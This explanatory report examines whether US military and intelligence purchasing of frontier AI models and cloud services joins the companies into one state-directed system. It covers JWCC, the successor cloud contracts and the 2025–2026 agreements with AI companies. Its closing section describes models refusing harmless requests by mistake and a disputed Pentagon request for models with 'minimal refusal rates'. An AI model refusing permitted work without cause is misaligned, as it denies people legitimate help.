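# Defense and intelligence purchasing of frontier AI, and whether it joins separate companies into one state-directed system

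## What would it mean for purchasing to join AI companies to the state?

United States military and intelligence agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) from competing private companies. They buy models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and the computing that runs them. Rival companies often hold places on the same contract. State integration is a condition in which separately owned companies act under common state direction. The familiar ways to produce it are nationalization and emergency orders. Whether a government could also produce it simply by being a customer depends a good deal on who buys what from whom, and under which kind of contract.

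### Buyers and sellers

The largest buyer is the Department of Defense, whose fiscal year 2026 budget reached $1 trillion, according to the Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). President Donald Trump gave the department a second name, the Department of War, by executive order in September 2025, but only Congress can change its legal name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

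Inside the department, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the office to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department founded in 2018. A December 2021 memo replaced the center with the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a presidential order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It does not mark a technical milestone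 or change any existing regulation.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's networks and buys computing for all of it. Some intelligence agencies belong to the department, including the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The Central Intelligence Agency is independent of it. Since 2023 the geospatial agency has been mainly responsible for the imagery side of Maven, a military program that uses AI to identify people, objects and possible targets.

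The companies that sell to these buyers include frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, and hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centers. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) used the term "frontier AI companies" in July 2025 when it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the department's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability of 2022. Google belongs to both groups, so adding the number of model suppliers to the number of cloud suppliers overstates the number of independent firms.

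Integrators build working systems out of other companies' models. Palantir, the best known, built the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to view the battlefield and choose targets. The CDAO's announcement listed Maven among the platforms through which defense staff reach commercial models, along with an Army workspace that runs on a product from another firm, Ask Sage. Toh and Ayoub describe a similar arrangement in a $100 million contest for software to direct drone swarms. One successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. In such arrangements, the model's developer may have no direct contract with the military for that system, in which case its say over how the model is used depends on its agreement with the integrator.

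### Ceilings, task orders and other transactions

An agency that needs computing for the next five years rarely knows how much, so it signs an umbrella contract and places orders later. Under Subpart 16.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, such a contract sets a minimum and a maximum. The government must order the minimum and may order more, and the company must deliver whatever the government orders, up to the maximum.

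A contract's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it. A contract with a $1 million minimum and a $1 billion ceiling commits the government to spending only $1 million. Results can also fall embarrassingly short of the ceiling. Toh and Ayoub cite an Army contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion, which yielded no effective prototype and which the Army has since reassigned to the weapons maker Anduril. The 2025 agreements with the four frontier AI companies likewise have ceilings of $200 million each, which shouldn't be counted as revenue.

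A task order is a specific purchase under an existing contract. In July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order for work on its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Where several companies hold the umbrella contract, the contracting officer must normally give each of them a fair opportunity to win each order, and may not choose a favorite beforehand. The regulation also establishes a preference for several holders over one, and a single-company contract above $150 million needs a written justification from the head of the agency. The government's recent overhaul of the regulation kept both the preference and the fair-opportunity rule, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Indefinite-Delivery Contracts / IDIQ Contracts*. A place on the contract therefore mostly gives a supplier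 the right to compete for orders, and the buyer can choose among rivals each time.

A company that loses a Defense Department order under an umbrella contract can protest only if the order is worth more than $25 million or exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value. The software company C3.ai protested on the second ground when the Defense Information Systems Agency used a task order to seek a platform for the department's AI software and data. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears such protests, denied it in *C3.ai, Inc* (2020).

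An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of these rules. The Federal Register's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) defines it as a legal instrument that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, and gives its purpose as attracting small firms and companies that do not normally work for the military. The department can use one for research, for a prototype, and for production after a prototype succeeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists exemptions from requirements on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing. Ethics and national-security rules still apply, but for prototypes the department must also hold a competition "to the maximum extent possible". The number of such actions the department recorded grew from 496 in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal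 year 2022.

This freedom lets each company bargain over its own terms, so two rivals might end up with different limits on how the military uses their models. But the exemptions also remove measures that Congress and regulators designed for transparency and accountability, and outsiders have more trouble learning the terms.

The remaining term, monopsony, means a market with one buyer, or with one buyer large enough to set terms. It is the reverse of monopoly, because the suppliers have nowhere else to sell. Whether a buyer is a monopsonist depends largely on how the market is defined. A shipyard that builds only nuclear submarines has one domestic customer. A company that sells AI subscriptions to the public has millions, but it may find that only a government will pay for a version that runs on classified networks. The textbook monopsonist pushes down the price, but it can also insist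 on terms unrelated to price, which bear more directly on state direction.

### Ownership, control and influence

American rules on foreign investors distinguish owning a company's shares from controlling the company, which means being able to decide what it does. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, part of the online federal code, defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". That power can come from a majority of the votes, board seats, a special share or a contract. A related rule for companies that do classified work, *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, also includes contracts among the means by which a foreign interest might direct a company's management or operations. These rules were written for foreign interests, not for Washington's hold over its own suppliers, but the same reasoning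 applies. If a contract can give a foreign investor control without a majority of the shares, it can in principle do so for a domestic buyer.

A government can come to direct a company in three ways. It can take ownership, through nationalization or a share with special voting rights. It can use legal command, as when a president invokes the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies put defense orders first. Or it can buy from the company and attach conditions to the purchase. These routes differ most in what the government can do if management refuses. An owner can dismiss the managers, and a government with a lawful order can ask a court to enforce it. A government acting only as a buyer can do no more than buy from someone else. Integration by purchase concerns only the third route, and the difficulty with the idea is that a company is free to turn down a contract.

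Some government acts are hard to classify. A White House memorandum can require agencies to include certain terms in their contracts, but it binds the agencies and affects a company only if the company chooses to sell to them. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from its own systems and from its contractors' government work. Its authority comes from law, but it takes effect through purchasing, by closing off sales, so it belongs with the third route.

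Large customers often influence their suppliers without controlling them. An airline that orders a hundred aircraft will specify the seats, inspect the factory and demand a discount, but the manufacturer still decides which aircraft to design next and sells the same model to the airline's competitors on whatever terms it can get. The National Law Review makes this distinction in its account of the foreign-ownership rules, where financial dependence counts as a form of influence and control means power over policies or operational decisions. A military customer that asks for stronger encryption is exercising the same kind of influence as the airline.

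Purchasing joins AI companies into one state-directed system only if the government's influence as a buyer extends beyond the product to decisions the companies would otherwise make for themselves. That influence must also push several companies in the same direction, because control over one contractor doesn't join it to the others.

### Five tests

Outsiders cannot watch the state direct companies, and much of the paperwork is secret. Toh and Ayoub point out that defense bodies with intelligence missions may classify part or all of their AI spending. After the AI office changed its name, Vincent found only two officials listed on its website. Outsiders can still search contracts, company accounts, official guidance and court filings for signs that would accompany state direction. The cases in this table are invented.

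| Test | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The companies depend on the buyer | Defense orders bring in 40 percent of a company's revenue, and no other customer could replace them | A company has a contract with a high ceiling, receives few orders and lives on sales to businesses and consumers |
| Rivals accept common terms | Every supplier signs the same clause and gives up its own limits on how the government uses its model | Suppliers share clauses on invoices and audits, but each negotiates its own limits on use |
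| They work in shared facilities that the buyer controls | Competing models run on one government network, where officials admit each model, see how staff use it and can remove it | Each company serves the military from its own data centers, as it would serve a bank |
| The buyer directs development | A company trains a new kind of model, or abandons a planned one, because the military asked | The military buys the same model as everyone else |
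| Refusal costs more than the lost sale | A company that declines the terms loses unrelated contracts, and other firms must stop using its products | The department buys from a rival, and the company that declined keeps all its other business |

Revenue is the obvious measure of a company's dependence on the state, but a company might instead need something only the state can supply, such as classified data or permission to work with it. The state can also depend on a company. Vendor lock-in is the difficulty of replacing a supplier once the buyer has built its systems around that supplier's product, and a department that cannot do without a company cannot convincingly threaten to leave it.

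Testing whether common contract terms join AI companies to the state requires looking at what those terms govern. Recent Defense Department guidance, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, supplies standard language for purchases of language models, including a provision that gives contractors 15 business days to answer a notice about outputs that may break the rules. Because that language concerns how a model behaves, it is a better candidate for a term that joins companies to the state than a clause on invoices. However, officials may tailor it to each purchase, so contracts written under the same guidance may still differ. Rivals can pass this test without consulting one another, as long as each signs with the same buyer.

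*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, in August 2026. Sharing a portal is weak evidence by itself that the companies have been joined to the state, since an online shop also lists competing brands on one page. It matters more who decides on admission and removal, who holds the records of use, and whether a company has another way to reach the same customers.

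The test on development is hard to apply to tailored work. In 2025 the CDAO described a "commercial-first approach", which means buying what the market already offers, and said in the same announcement that the companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a chain of tasks, for defense missions. Making a special version for one customer is ordinary business and does not by itself meet the test, which requires that the customer's wishes change what the company builds for everybody or what its researchers work on.

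A company that refuses a buyer's terms normally loses the sale. The test is whether the government also imposes a penalty that no private customer could. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is the obvious place to look for one. A credible threat might be enough, since companies that expect the penalty may never refuse.

A company can meet one of these tests without meeting another. The only maker of an essential part might earn all its revenue from the military and still dictate its own terms. Four companies might accept an identical clause because it doesn't burden them, or share a government network and still undercut one another on every order. A company with very little defense revenue might still suffer badly from a designation that frightened its commercial customers. A buyer has leverage when companies depend on it or would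 be harmed by refusing it. It might use that leverage to obtain common terms, shared facilities and directed development, or it might not use it. Companies also sometimes converge without pressure, because they want the work or agree with its purpose.

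## How do the military and intelligence cloud contracts work?

Large AI models run in data centers full of specialized chips, which most military units don't own. Units can instead rent computing power from a company that does, which is called cloud computing. The company usually also supplies storage, databases and other software. If the military rents from only a few cloud companies, rival AI models will run in the same data centers, on terms those companies have already accepted. The cloud contracts are therefore an obvious place to look for shared facilities and common terms that might join AI companies to the state.

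### From one supplier to four

The Defense Department first tried to build its main cloud with one company. It began pursuing the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract in 2017 and canceled it in 2021 after several lawsuits and complaints from cloud companies, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CIO Points Agencies to JWWC for Future Cloud Wants*. JEDI had a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. Oracle challenged the competition's rules before the award. Microsoft won in October 2019, and Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to Amazon had distorted the choice. A judge stopped the work in February 2020, and it never restarted.

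A single award of that size gave each losing company a reason to sue, because it stood to miss out on a decade of business. Several awards lower the stakes, since a company that loses one order can bid for the next. The department canceled JEDI in July 2021 and announced plans for a multi-vendor replacement the same month. It named the four holders of the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), on December 7, 2022, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*.

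Each company signed its own contract. Amazon's, which the department has released as Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), lists a "total award amount" of $9 billion. That is the ceiling for the whole program, shared across all four contracts.

### One purchase, step by step

An Army logistics command that wants to run a language model on secret maintenance records must first work out whether it has to use JWCC. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, set the rule in a memo of July 31, 2023, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO directs components to use JWCC enterprise cloud vehicle* (2023) quotes at length. The memo requires offices under the secretary of defense and the defense agencies to buy their cloud services through JWCC at every level of secrecy, moving over as their older contracts expire.

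The military services and the combatant commands, which direct operations in a region such as the Pacific, have more freedom. They must use JWCC for new secret and top-secret services, for services overseas and for the "tactical edge" (computers that troops carry or mount on vehicles near the fighting). They may buy ordinary unclassified services elsewhere, although an evaluation is required before an existing contract expires, according to a chart in DISA's *Understanding JWCC requirements under the DOD CIO’s 2023 Cloud Rationalization Memo* (2023). The logistics command's records are secret, so its staff must use JWCC.

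Next, they prepare the paperwork. DISA (2024) directs every unit that requests a JWCC order to an online tool that asks the buyer questions and helps assemble the purchase documents. Ryan McArthur, who worked on the program, compared the tool to the tax-return software TurboTax, MeriTalk reported. DISA also offers advice on the providers' services and costs, which helps a logistics staff with no cloud specialists.

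A contracting officer, the official who can commit the government's money, must then take charge of the purchase. DISA has its own contracting officers, but Sharon Woods, who ran its cloud office when the program began, said in Federal News Network's *DoD Cloud Exchange 2023* (2023) that JWCC "allows for decentralized ordering" and that a buyer could use an officer from outside DISA. Amazon's contract includes a 1 percent fee on decentralized orders by external agencies.

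The four companies now compete for the order under the fair-opportunity rule. Prices come from a JWCC catalog, so the buyer doesn't have to negotiate every service from scratch. The contracting officer picks a winner and issues the task order. The whole process averages 45 business days, or nine weeks, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). In 2023 Woods aimed for a maximum of 60 days and eventually an average of 30. If she meant calendar days, DISA has roughly reached the first goal but is far from the second.

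Amazon's contract has separate order lines for each level of secrecy. The unclassified line covers impact levels 2, 4 and 5, the department's grades for less sensitive data. The secret line covers level 6, and the top-secret line extends to intelligence and special programs with restricted access. The logistics command would order from the secret line and could add training or a help desk from a companion line. Alee Long, DISA's program manager for the contract, told the AFCEA conference that most JWCC work is at levels 5 and 6.

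The winning company provides the computing, and the command's own organization manages the environment it has bought. Sherman wrote in his memo that JWCC "is not a cloud management or hosting environment". Two units can order through JWCC without sharing a system, network or administrator. Even if both choose Amazon, they may share little beyond the contract and the company's data centers.

### Orders against the ceiling

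Officials have measured the program's size in different ways, so their figures can look contradictory. MeriTalk reported that John Hale, DISA's chief of product management and development, cited more than $3 billion in task orders on August 7, 2025. A later MeriTalk article by Perez put total orders at more than $3.9 billion as of the last fiscal year. The $7.2 billion figure reported by June 2026 is a different measure. In MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*, Jeff Marshall, who directs DISA's hosting and computing, gave it as the "total lifecycle award" of 205 task orders, which presumably includes years of service that customers have yet to buy.

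The lowest figure is $1 billion in obligations, the sums that the government has formally committed. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) bases this figure on data from GovTribe, a company that compiles federal contract records.

| What the figure counts | Date | Amount | Share of the $9 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task orders awarded | August 2025 | More than $3 billion | About 33 percent |
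| Total orders | End of fiscal year 2025 | More than $3.9 billion | About 43 percent |
| Lifecycle value of 205 task orders | June 2026 | Just over $7.2 billion | About 80 percent |
| Money obligated | September 2026 | About $1 billion | About 11 percent |

The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what the companies have earned. The average is about $35 million per order over the order's whole life, a modest sum for a hyperscaler.

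According to GovTribe, Amazon has $564 million of the obligations, or 55 percent, and Microsoft has $291 million, or 28 percent. Google and Oracle share the remaining 17 percent. Nobody has published a breakdown by company for the $7.2 billion, so one large order with most of its money still to come could make these shares misleading. Public contract databases also leave out classified purchases.

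Other gaps matter more for judging competition. Byron Stephenson, then acting vice director of DISA's hosting and computing office, did not tell reporters how many orders each military service had placed, though he mentioned large Army orders and growing Air Force use. DISA's published totals don't separate AI from payroll systems or storage, or show how many companies bid for each order. An order with four serious bids therefore counts the same as one with a single bid from the company already doing the work.

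### The Navy's central cloud office

Navy and Marine Corps units reach JWCC through the Navy's own buying office, the Neptune Cloud Management Office, which is their "single point of entry" for cloud services. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders for Google Cloud* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) announced competitive task orders for Google and Oracle on December 2, 2025. The orders pay for "landing zones", which are cloud accounts that the Navy sets up in advance so that new projects can start quickly. The orders cover data up to the secret level and give naval staff access to the companies' AI services, including generative AI.

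On June 16, 2026, the U.S. Navy announced Neptune task orders for all four JWCC companies. The office will put its cloud spending with each company on one dedicated order. It expects this to bring larger discounts and a clearer view of what the Navy spends. The Navy did not publish dollar amounts for either round.

When all four companies hold an order, they compete mainly when a naval command chooses where to put a project, and the Navy expects the wider choice to keep prices down. Pooling also strengthens the Navy as a buyer, because each company now bargains with one office that can see all its naval business. So far, there is evidence that the office has used this position to seek discounts and faster purchases. Asking a company to change its policies on how the military may use AI would be a different use of the same leverage, and nothing in the two announcements suggests such a request.

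### The successor

DISA began planning a replacement for JWCC in 2024, for a time called JWCC Next, partly because of a gap in the original contract. Hale explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation* that JWCC had focused on access to the hyperscalers, while other cloud-buying offices in the department were also using marketplaces where outside firms sell software on a hyperscaler's cloud. DISA modified JWCC to allow these marketplaces, which could let an AI model developer that isn't on the contract reach military customers through a company that is.

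In 2026 DISA widened the plan and renamed it the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. A notice reproduced on the contract-listing site FedOps described three contracts: one for hyperscalers, one for software sold as an online service and clouds run by smaller companies, and one for "Commercial Innovators & Small Businesses". DISA has since combined the last two into UCM Premier, and calls the hyperscaler contract UCM Core. Customers will still see three tiers, on a single marketplace that lists services instead of contracts.

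UCM Core has a ceiling of $21.6 billion, 2.4 times JWCC's, over a five-year base period and five optional years. DISA asked for bids on September 8, 2026, with an October 6 deadline, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. Any U.S.-based hyperscale cloud company could compete, so the next group of hosts could differ from JWCC's four. Marshall projected an award between July and September 2027, the last quarter of fiscal year 2027. DISA expects to invite bids for Premier in early 2027 and choose winners in the third quarter of that year. Hale had planned to seek bids for the hyperscaler contract by March 2026, so the schedule has already slipped. JWCC will overlap with its successor for a time.

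A company will need a provisional authorization, the department's initial security clearance for a cloud service, to join the second tier. It can join the third tier while still seeking one, so that military customers can try its product early, and it will move up once it has the authorization. Marshall told MeriTalk that DISA was also considering companies that hold approvals from civilian or intelligence agencies.

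The draft technical requirements for Core cover more than rented services. The draft, which DISA published in May and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026) describes, calls on the hyperscalers to offer AI at every level of classification, including in places with poor or broken connections, and to supply tools for labeling data and training models. Teams certified by the National Security Agency could stage attacks on both the government's and the companies' parts of the cloud.

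AFCEA reports that JWCC pushed the hyperscalers to provide environments at security levels that had no commercial equivalent, which shows that the buyer has already influenced what its suppliers make. That influence falls short of directed development, since the hyperscalers have kept selling their ordinary clouds to everyone else. The new AI requirements may not go further, because companies could meet them by installing existing models in classified data centers.

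### The intelligence agencies' clouds

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) moved to commercial cloud computing before the Pentagon did and, like the Pentagon, started with one company. In 2013 it gave Amazon a ten-year contract worth up to $600 million to build a cloud for all the intelligence agencies. IBM protested, but Amazon kept the contract after a court case. Amazon opened a region for top-secret data in 2014.

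In November 2020 the CIA brought in more suppliers through the Commercial Cloud Enterprise contract, or C2E. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle hold the contract and compete for task orders. It can run for 15 years, and early planning documents valued it in the tens of billions of dollars. Unlike DISA, the CIA doesn't publish order totals.

In 2021 the National Security Agency (NSA) chose Amazon as the sole supplier for a contract worth up to $10 billion, code-named WildandStormy, to host some of its most sensitive data. Microsoft protested. That October, the Government Accountability Office upheld part of the protest because it found flaws in how the NSA had evaluated the bids. The NSA reviewed its decision and chose Amazon again in 2022.

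All four JWCC companies are also on C2E, where IBM is the only other vendor. A model developer that wants to serve both the military and the intelligence agencies in commercial clouds will therefore choose from mostly the same hosts. But this overlap among suppliers doesn't make the government a single buyer. The CIA, the NSA and DISA each award their own contracts, and a company that loses favor with one can still win work from another.

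### Competition and the common layer

These arrangements can be read as a way to keep suppliers competing. The Defense Department can have four companies compete for its work, whereas JEDI would have left it with one, and the Navy added Google and Oracle when it could have stayed with the larger two. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that UCM Core also requires companies to let customers move data and applications in standard formats. If that works in practice, customers can leave a host more easily.

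The spending fits this reading less well. Amazon and Microsoft hold 83 percent of the obligations, so in practice the competition may be mostly between two companies. That could be because they make better bids, because they had classified data centers earlier, or because customers avoid the trouble of switching providers. Data on the number of bidders and how often customers switch would help distinguish these explanations.

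The other reading is that a central ordering office and a few shared hosts form a common layer that every AI model must pass through. Official policy supports part of this reading. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, says the chief information officer aims to consolidate the department's separate cloud contracts "under a single DoD umbrella contract". UCM Core would go beyond a shared contract, because one of its seven tasks, "centralized management and distributed control", would let the department set security policies, monitor compliance and open accounts automatically across its clouds.

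The military can also run AI models outside the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract. The services can still buy unclassified cloud computing through other contracts. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs its own private cloud, Stratus, and ten data centers, and a unit can install a model on equipment it owns. DISA administers JWCC but doesn't handle every purchase under it, because ordering is decentralized.

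New purchases of commercial cloud services for secret and top-secret work must normally go through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), whose four hosts are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the contract, so a unit that wants to run their models in a classified commercial cloud will normally need one of those four companies to host them. Google can host its own model, an advantage the other developers lack.

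But that layer consists largely of private companies, which hold some of its power themselves. A hyperscaler might refuse to carry a rival's model, or charge heavily to carry it, without any official having asked. The government can withhold an authorization, impose security rules or buy elsewhere. Those powers give it a strong say over the services it buys, but much less over what a model developer builds for the public or how it runs its research. Marshall told MeriTalk that DISA no longer wanted to "hand over the keys to the kingdom" to an industry partner and would set strategic direction itself. He was talking about managing the department's computing, which any large customer might want to keep control of.

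The new marketplace's second tier would admit smaller clouds, which could reduce dependence on the hyperscalers. But it would also bring software that units now buy in many places into a marketplace that DISA runs. How much central control this creates depends heavily on whether the department extends its 2023 rule to the military services' unclassified purchases. If it doesn't, a unit or supplier that dislikes the marketplace's terms can still do unclassified business elsewhere.

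## What have the frontier AI companies agreed to supply and share?

The Defense Department buys AI models under separate agreements from its cloud contracts. OpenAI signed the first in June 2025, and the department announced similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI the following month. For more than a year, outsiders knew little about these agreements beyond what was in press releases. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted the paperwork on its website. The government blacked out many passages before releasing the documents.

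### Four prototype agreements

All four are other transaction agreements for prototypes, and the department initially committed far less than the $200 million ceiling on each. HigherGov, which compiles federal contract records, lists $1,999,998 for OpenAI at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling. By March 31, 2026, the recorded value had risen by one dollar. About $2 million would pay a small team of engineers for a year, but it is far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

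Google's award notice, reprinted in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), has the same ceiling and opening sum as OpenAI's. This suggests that the department offered a standard package rather than negotiating a price with each company. Both companies originally expected to finish in about a year, but the department later moved OpenAI's end date from June 2026 to June 2027, making it a two-year agreement.

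OpenAI may have received more money than the record shows, because the record stops in March 2026 and public databases omit classified spending. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a separate prototype agreement with U.S. Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. HigherGov lists it as "AI platform training", worth up to $3.5 million, all of it already committed. On these records, that is more than the government had committed under OpenAI's better-known contract, which has a $200 million ceiling.

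The companies and the department described the work rather differently. The official notice for OpenAI's award mentioned prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office work. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI for Government* (2025) gave only examples from offices and network defense, such as helping service members and their families get health care and making data on weapons programs easier to search. It also required every use to be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies.

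Besides a model, Google would supply its own chips for training AI models, a product for building AI agents and access to its data centers in the contiguous United States, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. At least two of the four companies were selling government versions of their models by the day the department announced the awards. Anthropic had introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for defense and intelligence customers, in June, the month before the announcement, and xAI launched Grok for Government the same day as the announcement.

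Anthropic's models were the first used for sensitive work. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the department used them to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, both under the $200 million pilot and through Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations. In February 2026, Claude was the only model from the four companies on the military's classified systems, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported. The other three companies' models were available on unclassified systems.

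### What each side tells the other

All four agreements provide for information sharing well beyond what a software license requires. The department may give the companies three kinds of sensitive material: datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give the department access to their best language models and brief officials on the models' performance and their own expectations for how the technology will develop.

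The test datasets probably have the most influence on what the companies build. They can serve as benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers that developers use to score a model. If the department supplies a thousand satellite photographs in which analysts have marked every vehicle, a developer might find that its model confuses trucks with missile launchers and train the next version on similar pictures. The company would have a reason to make its model better at finding missile launchers, even without an order to do so, because its customer will look at the score.

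Under the provision, the purpose of the mission briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies". This is the clearest wording in the released text that connects military needs to what the companies build and when they release it. However, in the passages that The Intercept quotes, the companies may receive the briefings but are not required to build anything as a result.

Much of the advice goes from the companies to the department. Google's agreement calls on it to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy" on AI, and all four companies promised feedback on the department's plans for adopting frontier models. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on responsible deployment. A company that advises a customer on how quickly to adopt its products has an interest in recommending faster adoption. The four rivals can correct one another's claims about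 whose product is best, but they're unlikely to disagree about whether the military needs more frontier AI.

Engineers and policy staff from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an imagined crisis. For example, a model might misread radar data during a standoff at sea, and the players would have to work out who would notice the error, who could switch the model off, and what the ship would do in the meantime. These exercises can reveal a bad procedure before anyone relies on it. They also help the department's staff and the companies' staff get to know one another.

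The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. The stated purpose is "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this gives the companies a conflict of interest. She said their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race, and she wants independent assessments instead. The companies know things about their unreleased models that no outsider can, which is a good reason to ask for their forecasts but not to rely on them alone.

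Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, describes the arrangement as engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents do show regular contact, and they name autonomous systems, a term that covers both armed drones and driverless supply trucks, as an area for improving models. It is harder to tell how much of the companies' work concerned weapons, because the government removed the descriptions of many items the companies had to deliver.

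Despite this sharing, the military does not seem to tell suppliers how it uses their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A company may therefore be briefed on missions in advance but not learn afterwards what part its model played in them.

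### OpenAI engineers and a blacked-out section

By early 2026 the department wanted to move the companies' tools onto classified networks, so it negotiated amendments to the 2025 agreements. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its amendment on February 27. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

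Under a new clause, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use the system. They can work in the combatant commands, in the parts of the armed services under those commands, and in "warfighting support settings" generally. Software companies often station engineers with large customers, so the clause doesn't prove that OpenAI has become an arm of the military. But commands will come to rely on these engineers, who will learn what a command wants by watching it work and may well tell the people who train the models.

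The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The section could give OpenAI the right to monitor how the military uses its model, give officials the right to inspect OpenAI's work, or do something else. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI. OpenAI may have won a concession its rivals didn't get, but the difference might mean very little, because the government has yet to release the other companies' agreements for classified networks.

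OpenAI's agreement changed again within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported new wording in early March that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from brokers. Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. The new terms were more explicit than the ones OpenAI had signed, so the department's terms were open to some bargaining even after signature.

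OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also mentions a working group that the department plans to set up with leaders of the frontier AI companies and cloud providers, along with its own policy and operational staff. Most of the other arrangements connect a single company to the department. In the working group, competitors would discuss new capabilities and privacy with each other and their shared customer, so it is more likely to join the companies together than any clause in OpenAI's contract. It is unclear what the group would do. It could draft common rules, or it could do little more than meet regularly.

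### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. When The Intercept asked the public version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, for example, it declined. Models also refuse harmless requests by mistake. A model may refuse to summarize a captured bomb-making manual because of its subject, even though the analyst asking has a good reason. A military customer could want fewer refusals because it wants to avoid such mistakes, or because it wants help with things the developer meant to prevent.

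In early 2026 the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that the request was in a version of the contract labeled P00003, in a section on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defined these as models made for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates", but didn't specify which requests they should stop refusing. Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal rates" probably meant "little or no safeguards".

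Whether OpenAI agreed to this is in dispute. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, shows that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said The Intercept had received an earlier draft from the department. He said OpenAI rejected the language, the department removed it, and the signed agreement doesn't contain it.

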